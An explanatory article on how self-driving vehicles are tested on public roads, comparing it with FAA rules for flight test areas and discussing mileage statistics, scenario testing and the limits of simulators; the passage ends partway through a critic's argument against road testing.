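# Testing autonomous vehicles on public roads: test areas, safety cases and oversight

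## What does it mean to test a self-driving vehicle on a public road?

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software, rather than a person, do the driving for some or all of a journey. Companies already sell rides in them. In September 2026 Waymo, the market leader in the United States, had more than 4,000 vehicles running without a safety driver in 14 cities, and Tesla had more than 200 in Texas and Florida (Condon, 2026, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*). Both companies first ran their cars in ordinary traffic with staff on board to step in, among drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who had not agreed to take part. Companies still have to run new software in that traffic at some point.

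### The driving system and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers use worldwide and California has written into its regulations. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task while engaged. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching and reacting to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

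SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance in the everyday sense, and only Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. Level 5 would work wherever a competent human could drive, so the levels that matter for road testing today are these:

| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who copes with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system | The driver | The driver |
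| 3 | The ADS | The ADS | A person who must take over when the ADS requests it |
| 4 | The ADS | The ADS | The ADS |

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends to build, and SAE states that no set of tests can measure it. A prototype robotaxi is therefore a Level 4 vehicle even with an employee behind the wheel watching for mistakes, a job much like that of a motorist using a Level 2 system. Because a test vehicle's level reflects the manufacturer's intent, it is not evidence that the ADS works.

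The level also means little without the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and traffic that the makers designed the ADS to handle. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, because nothing unexpected can get onto the track. Waymo's ODD in 2020 was far harder. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes it as covering part of metropolitan Phoenix, on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, by day and night, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. A company may also test in only part of its ODD. A test programme's test area is the bounded set of roads and conditions in which it may run.

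A Level 4 vehicle that cannot continue safely, perhaps because a computer has failed or a storm has started, must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, without human help. It might park on the hard shoulder, but SAE's definition also allows it to stop in its lane, which is itself a risk on a busy road.

### One software version, from simulator to paid service

Suppose a developer rewrites the part of an ADS that handles left turns across oncoming traffic.

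The new version first runs in simulation, where it can attempt the same turn thousands of times with small changes and no risk of injury. Some scenes are invented and others come from real drives. When a human takes over from a Waymo vehicle, for instance, the company adds the event to a library and runs later versions of the software against it. The weak point is simulating how other road users would react. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a test car that begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The person at the wheel sees that the pedestrian isn't moving, takes over and resumes speed. If engineers then simulate what the ADS would have done but leave the rest of the recording unchanged, the car behind hits the test car. A real driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded car with a model of human braking and swerving, so the result depends on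 how accurate that model is.

The next stage is a closed course, a private road where employees play the oncoming traffic. The developer finds out whether a real vehicle, with real tyres, brakes and sensors, turns as the simulated one did. The people at risk are staff who know they are taking part in a test, but the vehicle meets only situations that somebody thought to stage. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, requires controlled testing before a manufacturer moves on to public roads. The manufacturer must imitate each intended ODD as closely as practicable and must itself reasonably conclude that the vehicle is safe to operate there.

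The third step is testing on a public road with a safety driver, a trained person in the vehicle who watches the ADS and takes over when it fails. The left turn now involves members of the public. An oncoming driver may flash their headlights to give way and then change their mind, or a cyclist may come out from behind a van. The developer is there to learn how the ADS handles such situations, but this is also the first step at which people outside the company can be hurt.

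A disengagement is any return of control from the ADS to a human, whether the ADS or the human initiates it. Most are of little consequence. When Waymo simulated what would have followed its disengagements in Phoenix, more than 99.9% led to no contact with anything. The important ones are those in which the safety driver corrects a dangerous failure, meaning an ADS error that would otherwise lead to a crash. The intervention protects the public, but it also prevents anyone from seeing what the ADS would have done. Waymo estimates this with the same kind of simulation, which Schwall and colleagues call informative but not definitive. A raw count of disengagements is a poor substitute. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that California had defined the reporting duty too loosely for companies to report consistently.

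In driverless testing, nobody in the vehicle can immediately take over the driving. Staff elsewhere may still help, such as by suggesting a path around roadworks while the ADS keeps driving. This step shows how the ADS performs without a person ready to take over, and whether it can stop safely, which supervised driving conceals. If the new left-turn software misjudges a gap, the other driver is now the only person who can prevent the crash. The test vehicle may also be carrying passengers.

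Commercial service adds fares, more vehicles and longer hours. Operators then encounter events too rare to turn up in a test programme, as well as worn parts and passengers who misuse the car. Because the fleet covers many more miles, it also exposes many more people to risk.

Real programmes are less orderly than this. In early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and only 5% to 10% of them were driverless, so the same service was at two different steps on the same streets, depending on the car. The next software version is usually already being tested in simulation at the same time.

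### Where testing stops and deployment starts

A company tests an ADS to learn about it and deploys it to carry people or goods. Test vehicles usually carry employees and invited riders rather than customers. The two activities also differ in law. California DMV defines testing as operation on public roads by a manufacturer's own people "for the purpose of assessing, demonstrating, and validating" the system. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as any operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. A manufacturer needs a separate permit for each stage. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it must start with a safety driver, move on to driverless testing and only then apply to run a commercial service, with 50,000 miles of testing at each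 phase for light vehicles.

California forbids fares in test vehicles, but a passenger can pay for a ride in a deployed vehicle that still has a safety driver. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, issues its own permits in addition to those from the DMV. As Chen and Shladover explain, the commission calls a service without fares a "pilot" and a service with fares a "deployment", and either kind can run with or without a driver.

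Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, where California's rules do not apply, further blurs the line between testing and commercial service. It opened in June 2025 with an employee in each car's front passenger seat to intervene if needed. Tesla tried cars without that employee in December and began carrying passengers in them early in 2026. Riders said they paid for these trips, and observers saw a second car following, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. One observer guessed that the second car was there for validation, meaning to check how the ADS performed, but nobody had officially confirmed this. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* described Tesla as "testing" unsupervised rides. The Austin fleet as a whole did not appear to be running without monitors until August 2026, according to Bonk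 (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

A passenger in one of those cars was therefore paying for a service that the company was apparently still evaluating. The danger to a cyclist in the next lane depends on how often the ADS makes a serious mistake and whether anyone is there to correct it, not on what the programme is called.

### Risk per mile, and the argument built on it

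The usual measure of that danger is risk per mile, the number of events divided by miles driven. Because crashes are rare, researchers normally quote it per million miles. In the Phoenix data that Schwall and colleagues published, Waymo's vehicles had 18 contacts with other road users or objects in a little over 6.1 million miles, or about 3 per million. Including the 29 further contacts that simulation predicted if safety drivers had not stepped in raises the rate to nearly 8. The lower rate describes the ADS together with its safety driver, while the higher one estimates the risk of the ADS alone.

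The choice of which events to count matters as much. Waymo counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, and expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injury. Estimating a meaningful rate of fatal crashes would require far more driving.

A collision rate based on few miles can be much too high or too low. Waymo's driverless cars covered only 65,000 miles in the period and had one collision, in the last month. That is about 15 per million miles, but the rate would have been zero if the count had ended a month earlier. The same caution applies to the claim that Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 3 contacts per million miles would average about one contact in 380,000 miles, and would have none about a third of the time by luck alone.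 It would be even more likely to have no incidents serious enough to be "notable". Tesla's figure is therefore consistent with either a very safe ADS or a fairly ordinary one.

No single number can show that a self-driving vehicle is safe, so developers and regulators have turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The evidence can come from simulation, closed courses, road mileage and the company's own procedures, and the developer has to explain why it is enough as a whole. California now requires a description of the safety case before it permits testing or deployment.

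A safety case for the first public drive cannot include the most direct evidence, a record of driving in the traffic concerned. Testing in simulation and on closed courses can remove many faults beforehand, but the company still has to drive the vehicle in public traffic before anyone knows it is safe there. The people around the vehicle bear part of the risk during that testing.

The difficulty can remain after the test programme ends. Chen and Shladover compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco for human Uber drivers, automated vehicles with safety drivers, and the driverless cars of Waymo and its then rival Cruise. The supervised vehicles had about the same crash rate as the Uber drivers, while Waymo's driverless cars had a lower rate and Cruise's a higher one. Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were still too small to show whether the automated systems were safer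 or less safe than human drivers in the city. Their data ran to August 2023, when the Public Utilities Commission approved permits for paid driverless service there.

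## How does aviation keep test flights away from the public?

As with a new self-driving car, nobody can be sure how a new aircraft behaves until somebody operates it. Aviation protects the public mainly by restricting what test aircraft fly over. In the United States, section 91.305 of the federal aviation regulations, titled *Flight test areas* in the government's online eCFR, allows flight tests only over open water or "sparsely populated areas", and only where air traffic is light.

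The rule protects people on the ground and in other aircraft, and it applies to amateur builders as well as to manufacturers such as Boeing. It sets no numerical limit on houses or air traffic, so its effect depends largely on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, applies it to each aircraft. Most of the detail is in the FAA's instructions to its inspectors, called orders. These centre on the flight test area, the airspace over water or thinly populated land to which the FAA confines an unproven aircraft.

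### Permission to fly an unproven aircraft

An airliner or an ordinary private plane has a standard airworthiness certificate, which means it meets the FAA's published requirements. A prototype cannot have one because the flights that would produce evidence that it meets them have not taken place. The FAA gives it an experimental certificate instead.

The FAA issues experimental certificates only for particular purposes, which are listed in its *Order 8130.2L* of January 2026. The two that matter most for new designs are research and development, which covers trying out an idea, and showing compliance with regulations, which covers flights that gather evidence for official approval of the design. Other purposes include crew training, air racing, market surveys and flying home-built aircraft.

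The applicant writes a "program letter" describing the aircraft, what it will do and where, and roughly how many flights or hours that will take. The FAA uses the letter to set operating limitations. These are binding conditions that form part of the certificate, and the pilot must carry them on board. A research aircraft may fly only the tests and configurations in the letter. Only people essential to the purpose of the flight may be on board, and the pilot must tell them that the aircraft is experimental. In 2017 the certificate lasted a year for research and compliance flights, but the current limit is three years, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulations.

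The central condition is in section 91.319(b). The aircraft must stay in its flight test area until the operator has shown that a pilot can control it throughout its normal range of speeds and in every manoeuvre it will perform, and that it has no hazardous operating characteristics or design features. Meeting this condition falls well short of showing that the aircraft is fit to carry the public.

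### How the FAA draws a flight test area

The FAA's fullest procedure for designing flight test areas is for unmanned aircraft, which a pilot flies by radio from the ground, and appears in *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Order 8130.34C, 2013). The boundary of the test area matters more for these aircraft because they carry no crew, so people outside the aircraft bear all the physical risk.

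A company that wanted to test a new unmanned aircraft first had to plot its proposed flight area on an aeronautical chart, a topographical map or a satellite image. It gave the planned altitude, the latitude and longitude of each corner and the length of each side, or the centre and radius if the area was a circle. It submitted this before the rest of its application so that the FAA could identify an unworkable site early. The FAA then had to judge whether the area was larger than the programme reasonably needed, so a company that planned only take-offs and gentle turns would have had trouble justifying a hundred miles of desert.

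FAA staff next questioned the company about its engineering, software and test procedures, and visited the site. They expected to see a test flight as soon as they had issued the certificate, partly to check the area.

The aircraft then stayed inside the boundary until it met the same test of control and freedom from hazards. The FAA could also require a minimum number of flight hours. After that, the company could move to an operating area, which was typically larger, extended higher and reached further from the operator. In some programmes the two areas were identical. The operating area also had to be over open water or thinly populated land with light air traffic, so passing the test did not allow the company to fly over a city.

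Reaching the test area safely can be hard because many airports have towns around them. Under the 2013 rules, an aircraft could leave such an airport only if there was a corridor that gave it a reasonable chance of making an emergency landing without endangering anyone else. The FAA chose the route that exposed the fewest people and the least property, and wrote it into the operating limitations. After flying out, the aircraft had to operate from an outlying airport until tests had shown that it was controllable and safe. If there was no such corridor, the FAA refused the certificate and told the applicant to move the aircraft to a more suitable airport.

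In September 2017, the FAA replaced this order with Order 8130.34D, *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft*. The new order kept the coordinates, the limit on size and the corridors, but softened the rule on refusal, so that inspectors "may deny" a certificate until they and the applicant agree on a suitable site.

The bigger change was a points score for risk, which sorts unmanned aircraft into three groups. Flying higher or closer to an airport with a control tower can move an aircraft into a higher group, which means the company must do more before the FAA authorises the change. In the lowest group, the company does not need a flight test plan. The FAA justified this lighter treatment by citing baseline precautions already in place, including licensed pilots, daylight flying, observers who keep the aircraft in sight and the avoidance of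 densely populated areas. Flying in an empty location therefore reduces the other evidence the FAA asks for.

The 2017 order is much stricter about unmanned aircraft that follow a preprogrammed flight and whose pilots cannot change the speed, altitude, heading or route. Flying them is roughly aviation's equivalent of driverless testing. The FAA bans these aircraft outside active restricted or warning areas, which are blocks of airspace that the government sets aside for hazardous activity. The ban does not apply to an aircraft that has lost its radio link and is following a preplanned procedure.

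Permanent test ranges already have this sort of airspace. Edwards Air Force Base, in California's Mojave Desert, has restricted airspace and dry lakebeds where a pilot in trouble can land. Unmanned aircraft also have official test sites. Under the 2017 order, authorised representatives at those sites can issue experimental certificates themselves, which the 2013 order did not allow.

### The evidence for leaving the area

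The time an aircraft with a pilot on board must spend in its test area varies widely. The FAA tells inspectors that one hour may be enough after a minor alteration, while a prototype jet may need far longer. Instead of setting a number of hours, inspectors can also keep the aircraft in the area until it has finished its test programme.

Builders of home-made aircraft traditionally had to complete 25 or 40 hours of test flights. According to the Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents them, they can now choose a task-based programme instead, completing a set list of tests however many hours that takes. This seems the better measure, because a pilot could spend 40 hours circling an airfield at one comfortable speed and learn almost nothing about how the aircraft behaves when it flies too slowly.

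As proof, an inspector may accept the pilot's signed statement in the maintenance records that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. Inspectors can witness flights or examine the aircraft, but they do not have to. Pilots have good reason to be careful about signing because they will probably fly the aircraft again, though this incentive is weaker for pilots who fly it from the ground.

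Some restrictions remain after an aircraft is released from its test area. Under Order 8130.2L, a research aircraft may cross a densely populated area only to take off or land. A home-built aircraft may also cross one if it is high enough to glide to a safe landing after an engine failure. The FAA bars rocket-powered aircraft, and those that a single system failure would make uncontrollable, from flying over densely populated areas at all, carrying passengers or flying at night.

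The tests also determine what the aircraft may do afterwards. For most experimental purposes, the pilot must not attempt untested manoeuvres or exceed the weights, speeds and balance limits covered by earlier flights. An owner who wants to go beyond these limits must return the aircraft to its first test phase, which the FAA calls Phase I. A major modification also returns the aircraft to Phase I, where it may not fly everywhere it could before, even if it had a safe record in its old configuration.

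### How test crews approach a limit

Flying over a desert protects the public but does little for the crew, who have to test how the aircraft behaves near the limits of its performance. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (Order 4040.26C, 2021) sets out how to manage the danger to them. It covers the official flight tests the FAA uses to check a design, including those it delegates to company staff.

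One of its examples is a test of minimum control speed, the lowest speed at which a pilot can control a multi-engined aeroplane after one engine fails. The team first lists what might go wrong. The crew could lose control, perhaps by slowing until the wings no longer produce enough lift, and the aircraft could hit the ground. An engine could also fail from lack of fuel or disturbed air at its inlet. The team has to trace the causes and effects of each hazard separately.

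It then rates each hazard's probability in five steps from "improbable" to "frequent", and its severity in five steps from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". These ratings are judgements, and the FAA warns that they do not correspond to the probability values engineers use to analyse an aircraft's systems. A chart combines the two ratings into a risk level. For example, a hazard that could seriously injure the crew but rarely occurs counts as medium risk.

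| Risk level | Meaning | Who may approve the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No more dangerous than normal flying | The project's own pilot or flight test engineer |
| Medium | More dangerous than normal flying | A flight safety officer, or another FAA test pilot or engineer who did not help to write the plan |
| High | Significant risk to people, equipment or property | A flight test section manager who is not flying the test |
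| Avoid | Unacceptable risk | Nobody, unless the team can reduce the probability or the consequences |

The team assigns these risk levels before considering any precautions. Otherwise, it might rate a dangerous test as low risk and then approve its own plan. The FAA recommends a second rating that includes the precautions, to show how much they help.

Besides taking precautions that make an accident less severe, such as fitting a parachute that stops a spin, test teams make one less likely by approaching a limit in small steps. This is called build-up. In the minimum control speed test, the crew might start well above the predicted speed, slow down by a few knots and record how much rudder the pilot needs to fly straight. Engineers compare the result with their prediction before the crew goes any slower. The FAA tells teams to leave enough time for this comparison. If the aircraft needs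 more rudder than expected, the team finds out while the pilot still has some in reserve.

The crew also agrees in advance on "knock-it-off" criteria, the readings or events at which it will abandon the test, and on who will make that decision. It may rehearse in a simulator, set a minimum altitude or have a second aircraft fly alongside to watch for trouble. The FAA wants as few people on board as the test safely allows.

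Build-up works best when danger grows gradually and gives some warning. Flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy a wing, may go from mild to violent with a speed increase of only a few knots. A warning also helps only if engineers interpret it correctly. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled during a take-off test at Roswell, New Mexico, and all four people on board died. Investigators found that the aircraft had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier test flights and that the company had not properly established why.

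The worst category on the severity scale, "catastrophic", is the loss of aircrew life or of the aircraft. The scale has no category for deaths on the ground, presumably because section 91.305 already keeps the tests away from people there. A team that flew over a city could not use the scale unchanged, because it would leave out most of the people at risk.

Crews must report accidents and any event that proved riskier than the test plan assumed. The FAA removes details that would identify who submitted the report and circulates the lessons, so a near miss at one company can lead another to change its test plan.

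### The August 2026 change for home-built aircraft

Until recently, the FAA assigned each home-built aircraft its own flight test area. Under Order 8130.2L, the inspector described this area in the aircraft's operating limitations, and the area could be no larger than the planned manoeuvres and tests required. The inspector also specified which airports the aircraft could fly from.

Builders had already objected to an earlier version of the order, which restricted the first phase of testing to one airport unless the builder could justify a second. General Aviation News (2025) reported that the FAA had reversed this restriction after complaints from EAA, whose government relations director called needless limits "detrimental to safety and the flight testing process itself". The objection has some merit, since a pilot with an untried aircraft might prefer a longer runway elsewhere. Yet a year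 later, Order 8130.2L again directed inspectors to list only one home airfield, though they could add a second with valid justification.

In August 2026 the FAA stopped automatically assigning a specific test area to each home-built aircraft, according to EAA's *FAA Issues Order 8130.2M*. Builders may now test anywhere in the United States that satisfies section 91.305, and they decide whether a particular airport and its surroundings qualify. The FAA can still assign an area if it considers that necessary for safety.

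The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*, in the draft published for comment, would drop much of the old wording. For the first test phase, it requires only daylight, good visibility and an area that complies with section 91.305, and it no longer names airports or limits the area's size. It still requires a set number of hours or a list of tasks in their place. The draft also drops a limit in Order 8130.2L that kept most research aircraft within half their range of their home airport, even after they had passed their tests.

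The draft leaves inspectors some control over the test area. Applicants still have to describe where they will fly, and an inspector who finds the area unsuitable can ask for more information or deny the certificate. Section 91.319(b) still refers to an area that the FAA assigns, but in effect the FAA now assigns every part of the country that meets the rule.

The prohibition on testing over populated areas is therefore unchanged, but an inspector no longer approves a particular piece of land before the first flight. A builder can now misjudge what "sparsely populated" means, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong. EAA welcomed the change on behalf of its members, but acknowledges that whether the flexible wording lasts depends on how responsibly they use it. The order is too new for accident figures to show whether the risk to people on the ground has changed.

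The draft would let a company with FAA approval to produce aircraft take off and land over a densely populated area before the aircraft has passed its tests, provided it could make an emergency landing at any point "without undue hazard" to people below. Some flight over people is hard to avoid when the factory runway is in a city, and the draft would allow it for the few minutes at each end of a flight.

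### From test flights to a type certificate

A home-builder can fly for recreation under an experimental certificate, but a manufacturer that wants to sell aircraft to airlines needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The requirements are written before the official tests begin, and include structural strength, how the aircraft handles at low speed and what happens when a system fails. The manufacturer gathers evidence from analysis, ground tests and flights under an experimental certificate.

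The applicant has to show that the design complies, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA's 2026 draft puts the burden of proof on the applicant and lets inspectors stop work if the evidence is insufficient. The FAA then issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which allows the official flight tests to begin. Its pilots fly some of these tests, and it delegates others to approved people, who may work for the manufacturer. Each aircraft built to the approved design can then receive a standard airworthiness certificate.

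The whole sequence works because empty airspace exists and an aircraft behaves there much as it does elsewhere. Engineers who measure a wing's stall speed over the Mojave Desert can calculate its stall speed over Los Angeles by correcting for weight and air density. The people below have no effect on the result, so engineers lose very little information by testing away from them.

Engineers can also specify what they need to test. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, weights and loads within which it can safely fly. These combine in many ways, but there are only a few quantities to measure, and engineers can use results at several points to infer much of what happens in between. This makes build-up possible. It also lets the FAA turn test results into operating limits that a pilot can read from an instrument. Written requirements give the company and the FAA a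 common standard for deciding when the company has tested enough.

This method still exposes some people to risk. Test crews knowingly accept serious risks on everyone else's behalf, though they are trained. Sparsely populated areas also have some people in them, and section 91.305 does not require their consent.

Test flights also cannot reveal everything that happens in service. A test programme uses a few carefully maintained aircraft flown by specially trained pilots, while airlines fly hundreds of aircraft for decades with crews of varying experience. The Boeing 737 MAX had already received its type certificate when two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software responded to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. Regulators around the world grounded the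 fleet, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software.

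## Why can a self-driving vehicle not be proved safe away from the public?

Companies can test aircraft away from the public because an aircraft flies over a desert much as it flies over a city. The case for testing self-driving cars on public roads is that no place closed to the public offers similar driving conditions. This case has four premises: serious crashes are so rare per mile that a company cannot measure their rate before release; nobody can list in advance all the situations that cause them; other road users react to the vehicle; and simulators and closed tracks contain only what their builders put in.

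If all this is true, a developer that has finished every private test will still not know how safe its ADS is. But each premise needs some qualification, which limits what a company can use the argument to justify.

### How many miles would be enough?

Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

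Let r be the chance of a death in any one mile, and suppose it never changes. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is very small. The further a fleet drives without killing anyone, the harder it is to believe that r is as high as the human rate. For 95% confidence (C = 0.95), the fleet must drive until one with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting that far:

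e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / r

The numerator of that fraction is nearly 3, and dividing it by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means a vehicle less safe than the human benchmark would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the vehicle is safer than a human driver. Calculating the probability that the vehicle is safe also requires an estimate of how likely that seemed before the test, and good earlier evidence can reduce the miles needed.

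The 275 million miles is also a minimum. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Many good vehicles would also fail. One with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, rather than no worse, takes much longer.

| What the company wants to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
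|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The columns on the right suggest a shortcut, which is to count crashes instead of deaths. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, proposed this approach. Bishop argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal, so about a million miles would be enough. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each. This is a reasonable way to get an early answer, but it assumes that an ADS has the same mix of minor and severe crashes as human drivers. A system that rarely bumped into other cars but sometimes failed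 to see pedestrians would do well on this measure, even though seat belts would not protect the pedestrians it hit.

Fleets have also grown far beyond RAND's hundred cars. The 4,000 vehicles Waymo had by September could cover 275 million miles in under four months at RAND's nonstop pace. Waymo (2026) put its total at nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but it accumulated most of them by running a service among the public. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that safety would probably be easy to demonstrate once many people were using the vehicles, but that there was no proven, practical way to do it beforehand. Even a very large total is hard to interpret, because the formula assumes a constant rate and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, developers update their software and move into new places while they are counting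 miles.

Companies can cite the calculation as a reason to test on public roads, but by the same calculation, road testing before release cannot prove a vehicle safe either. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", and that some uncertainty would remain even with better methods.

A test fleet can still find faults, and it can rule out a very bad vehicle. If a fleet completes the 50,000 miles that California requires without a crash, the formula gives 95% confidence that its vehicles crash less than once in about 17,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about once in 526,000 miles.

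### Situations that nobody listed

If rare situations cause serious crashes, a developer might collect all of them and test each one, without waiting for them to occur on the road. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes this approach, called scenario-based verification, and the difficulty of listing every possible driving situation. A scene with just ten features, such as the light, the road surface and the speed of the car ahead, each with ten possible values, already has ten billion versions.

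A list can also include the right type of situation and miss the version that matters. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. Any tester would think of a pedestrian crossing a road. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle loaded with shopping bags, and investigators found that the car had misidentified her and the bicycle, according to Evans (2019), in *How safe is testing of autonomous cars on public roads?*

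According to the National Academies' *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (2021), airliners still carry pilots because aircraft designers have no satisfactory answer to what happens when automation fails or, much more likely, meets circumstances they did not anticipate. A driverless car has to cope with those circumstances without a human to take over.

But strange events are only part of the problem. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer can stage a great deal of ordinary traffic in private, and should test the situations that are easy to list even though it is impossible to list them all.

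Developers can also expose an ADS to real surprises without letting it drive. In what Kalra calls shadow mode, a person drives an ordinary car while the ADS on board receives the sensor data and computes what it would do. Its outputs don't control the car, and engineers later compare them with what the driver did. A manufacturer with many cars on the road could gather years' worth of test driving in weeks, at almost no extra risk. Kalra warned that the method still needed to be validated, and that it might be expensive or unavailable to a developer with no fleet of human-driven cars.

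It also shares a weakness with replaying recorded drives in simulation, because the recording doesn't show how other drivers would have responded to the ADS.

### Road users who react

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* uses this point to argue against relying on simulation. Suppose a developer tests its driving policy, the part of the ADS that chooses manoeuvres, in a simulator that estimates the probability of an accident to within one in a billion of the true figure. If the developer then changes the policy, human drivers may respond to the new behaviour in a way that never came up before and that the simulator does not include. The simulator's estimate for the new policy may then be badly wrong, even though its estimate for the old one was correct.

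For example, a vehicle running the new software might wait a little longer before turning left. Drivers who always waited behind the old version might start pulling around the vehicle into the oncoming lane. The simulator would not have included this behaviour, because nobody had seen it happen.

The paper concludes that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself. This seems too strong as a general rule. The example proves that a simulator's accuracy is not guaranteed to carry over to new software, but it does not show how large the error will usually be. Other drivers will probably not notice slightly smoother braking, but they may well notice an empty driver's seat or a car that hesitates at every junction. A developer therefore needs new evidence from traffic when the vehicle's behaviour changes in ways other people can see.

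Tests on a closed track do not prove a self-driving vehicle safe, because the employee driving the oncoming car knows which vehicle is being tested and probably knows what it is about to do.

### What simulators leave out

A simulator can mislead its users by leaving out something important, such as the glare of a low sun on a wet road, or by getting something wrong, such as having pedestrians always look before they cross. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) calls these sins of omission and commission.

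Every simulator has errors, and whether they matter depends on the task. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on artificial rain, defines a simulation as valid when its difference from reality is small enough for the intended task, which the tester has to establish with real-world data. Artificial rain that makes the road realistically slippery is good enough for testing brakes, but it may be useless for testing a camera if the drops are the wrong size.

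Some of those data can be collected without driving an ADS among the public. The rain paper describes engineers running the same driving software in a simulator and on a real road, then comparing the steering angle, sideways error and acceleration. A company could make that comparison using a private road. It could also put cameras at junctions, or record traffic from cars that people are driving, to find out how often drivers in Phoenix run red lights. But neither method would show how those drivers respond to the company's own vehicle.

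Newer simulators weaken the premise that a simulator contains only what its builders put in. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model, an AI system that generates video and other sensor data as a scene unfolds. A spokeswoman told TTNews that older simulators were "constrained by the on-road data they collect", whereas this one could produce situations the fleet had never encountered. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), these include tornadoes and wandering elephants.

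It is then hard to know whether the invented scene is realistic. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate such models would lead to deaths. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the "ground truth" was when one AI system was supplying another. Waabi, a developer of self-driving vehicles, responded with a comparison of how its vehicle drove in matching real and simulated tests, and reported a realism score of 99.7%.

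This is much better than an unsupported claim of realism, and Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, wants such proof to be required before simulated tests can be used to approve vehicles. But a simulator can match reality almost all the time and still be wrong in the two seconds before a rare crash, when accuracy matters most. It is also difficult to compare companies. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of the research, found that engineers use "fidelity", "realism" and "validity" in overlapping and inconsistent ways.

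### The case for replacing road tests

Michael DeKort, a former Lockheed Martin engineer who worked on aircraft simulation, thinks the huge mileage figures are a reason to avoid testing on public roads. In *Testimony before Senate Transportation Committee*, DeKort (2022) urged Kansas legislators to oppose a bill on self-driving vehicles. He wanted developers to do most of their work in simulators built to aerospace and military standards and checked against the real world. They would test on roads only where they could show a need, and would run each test "like a movie set". An earlier magazine article, *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (DeKort, 2019), called it a myth that supervised driving on public roads was the best or only way to develop the technology.

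Part of DeKort's argument is about cost. An ADS that relies on machine learning has to encounter a situation many times before it handles it well, and in ordinary traffic each situation arises only by chance. He cites an estimate, which he credits to Toyota, that this would take a trillion miles of driving, and he puts the cost at $300 billion. He also believes the method requires people to get hurt, because the system must experience a crash to learn from it, so the safety driver cannot always intervene. He objects that the simulators most companies use come from video games and reproduce tyres, road surfaces and sensors poorly.

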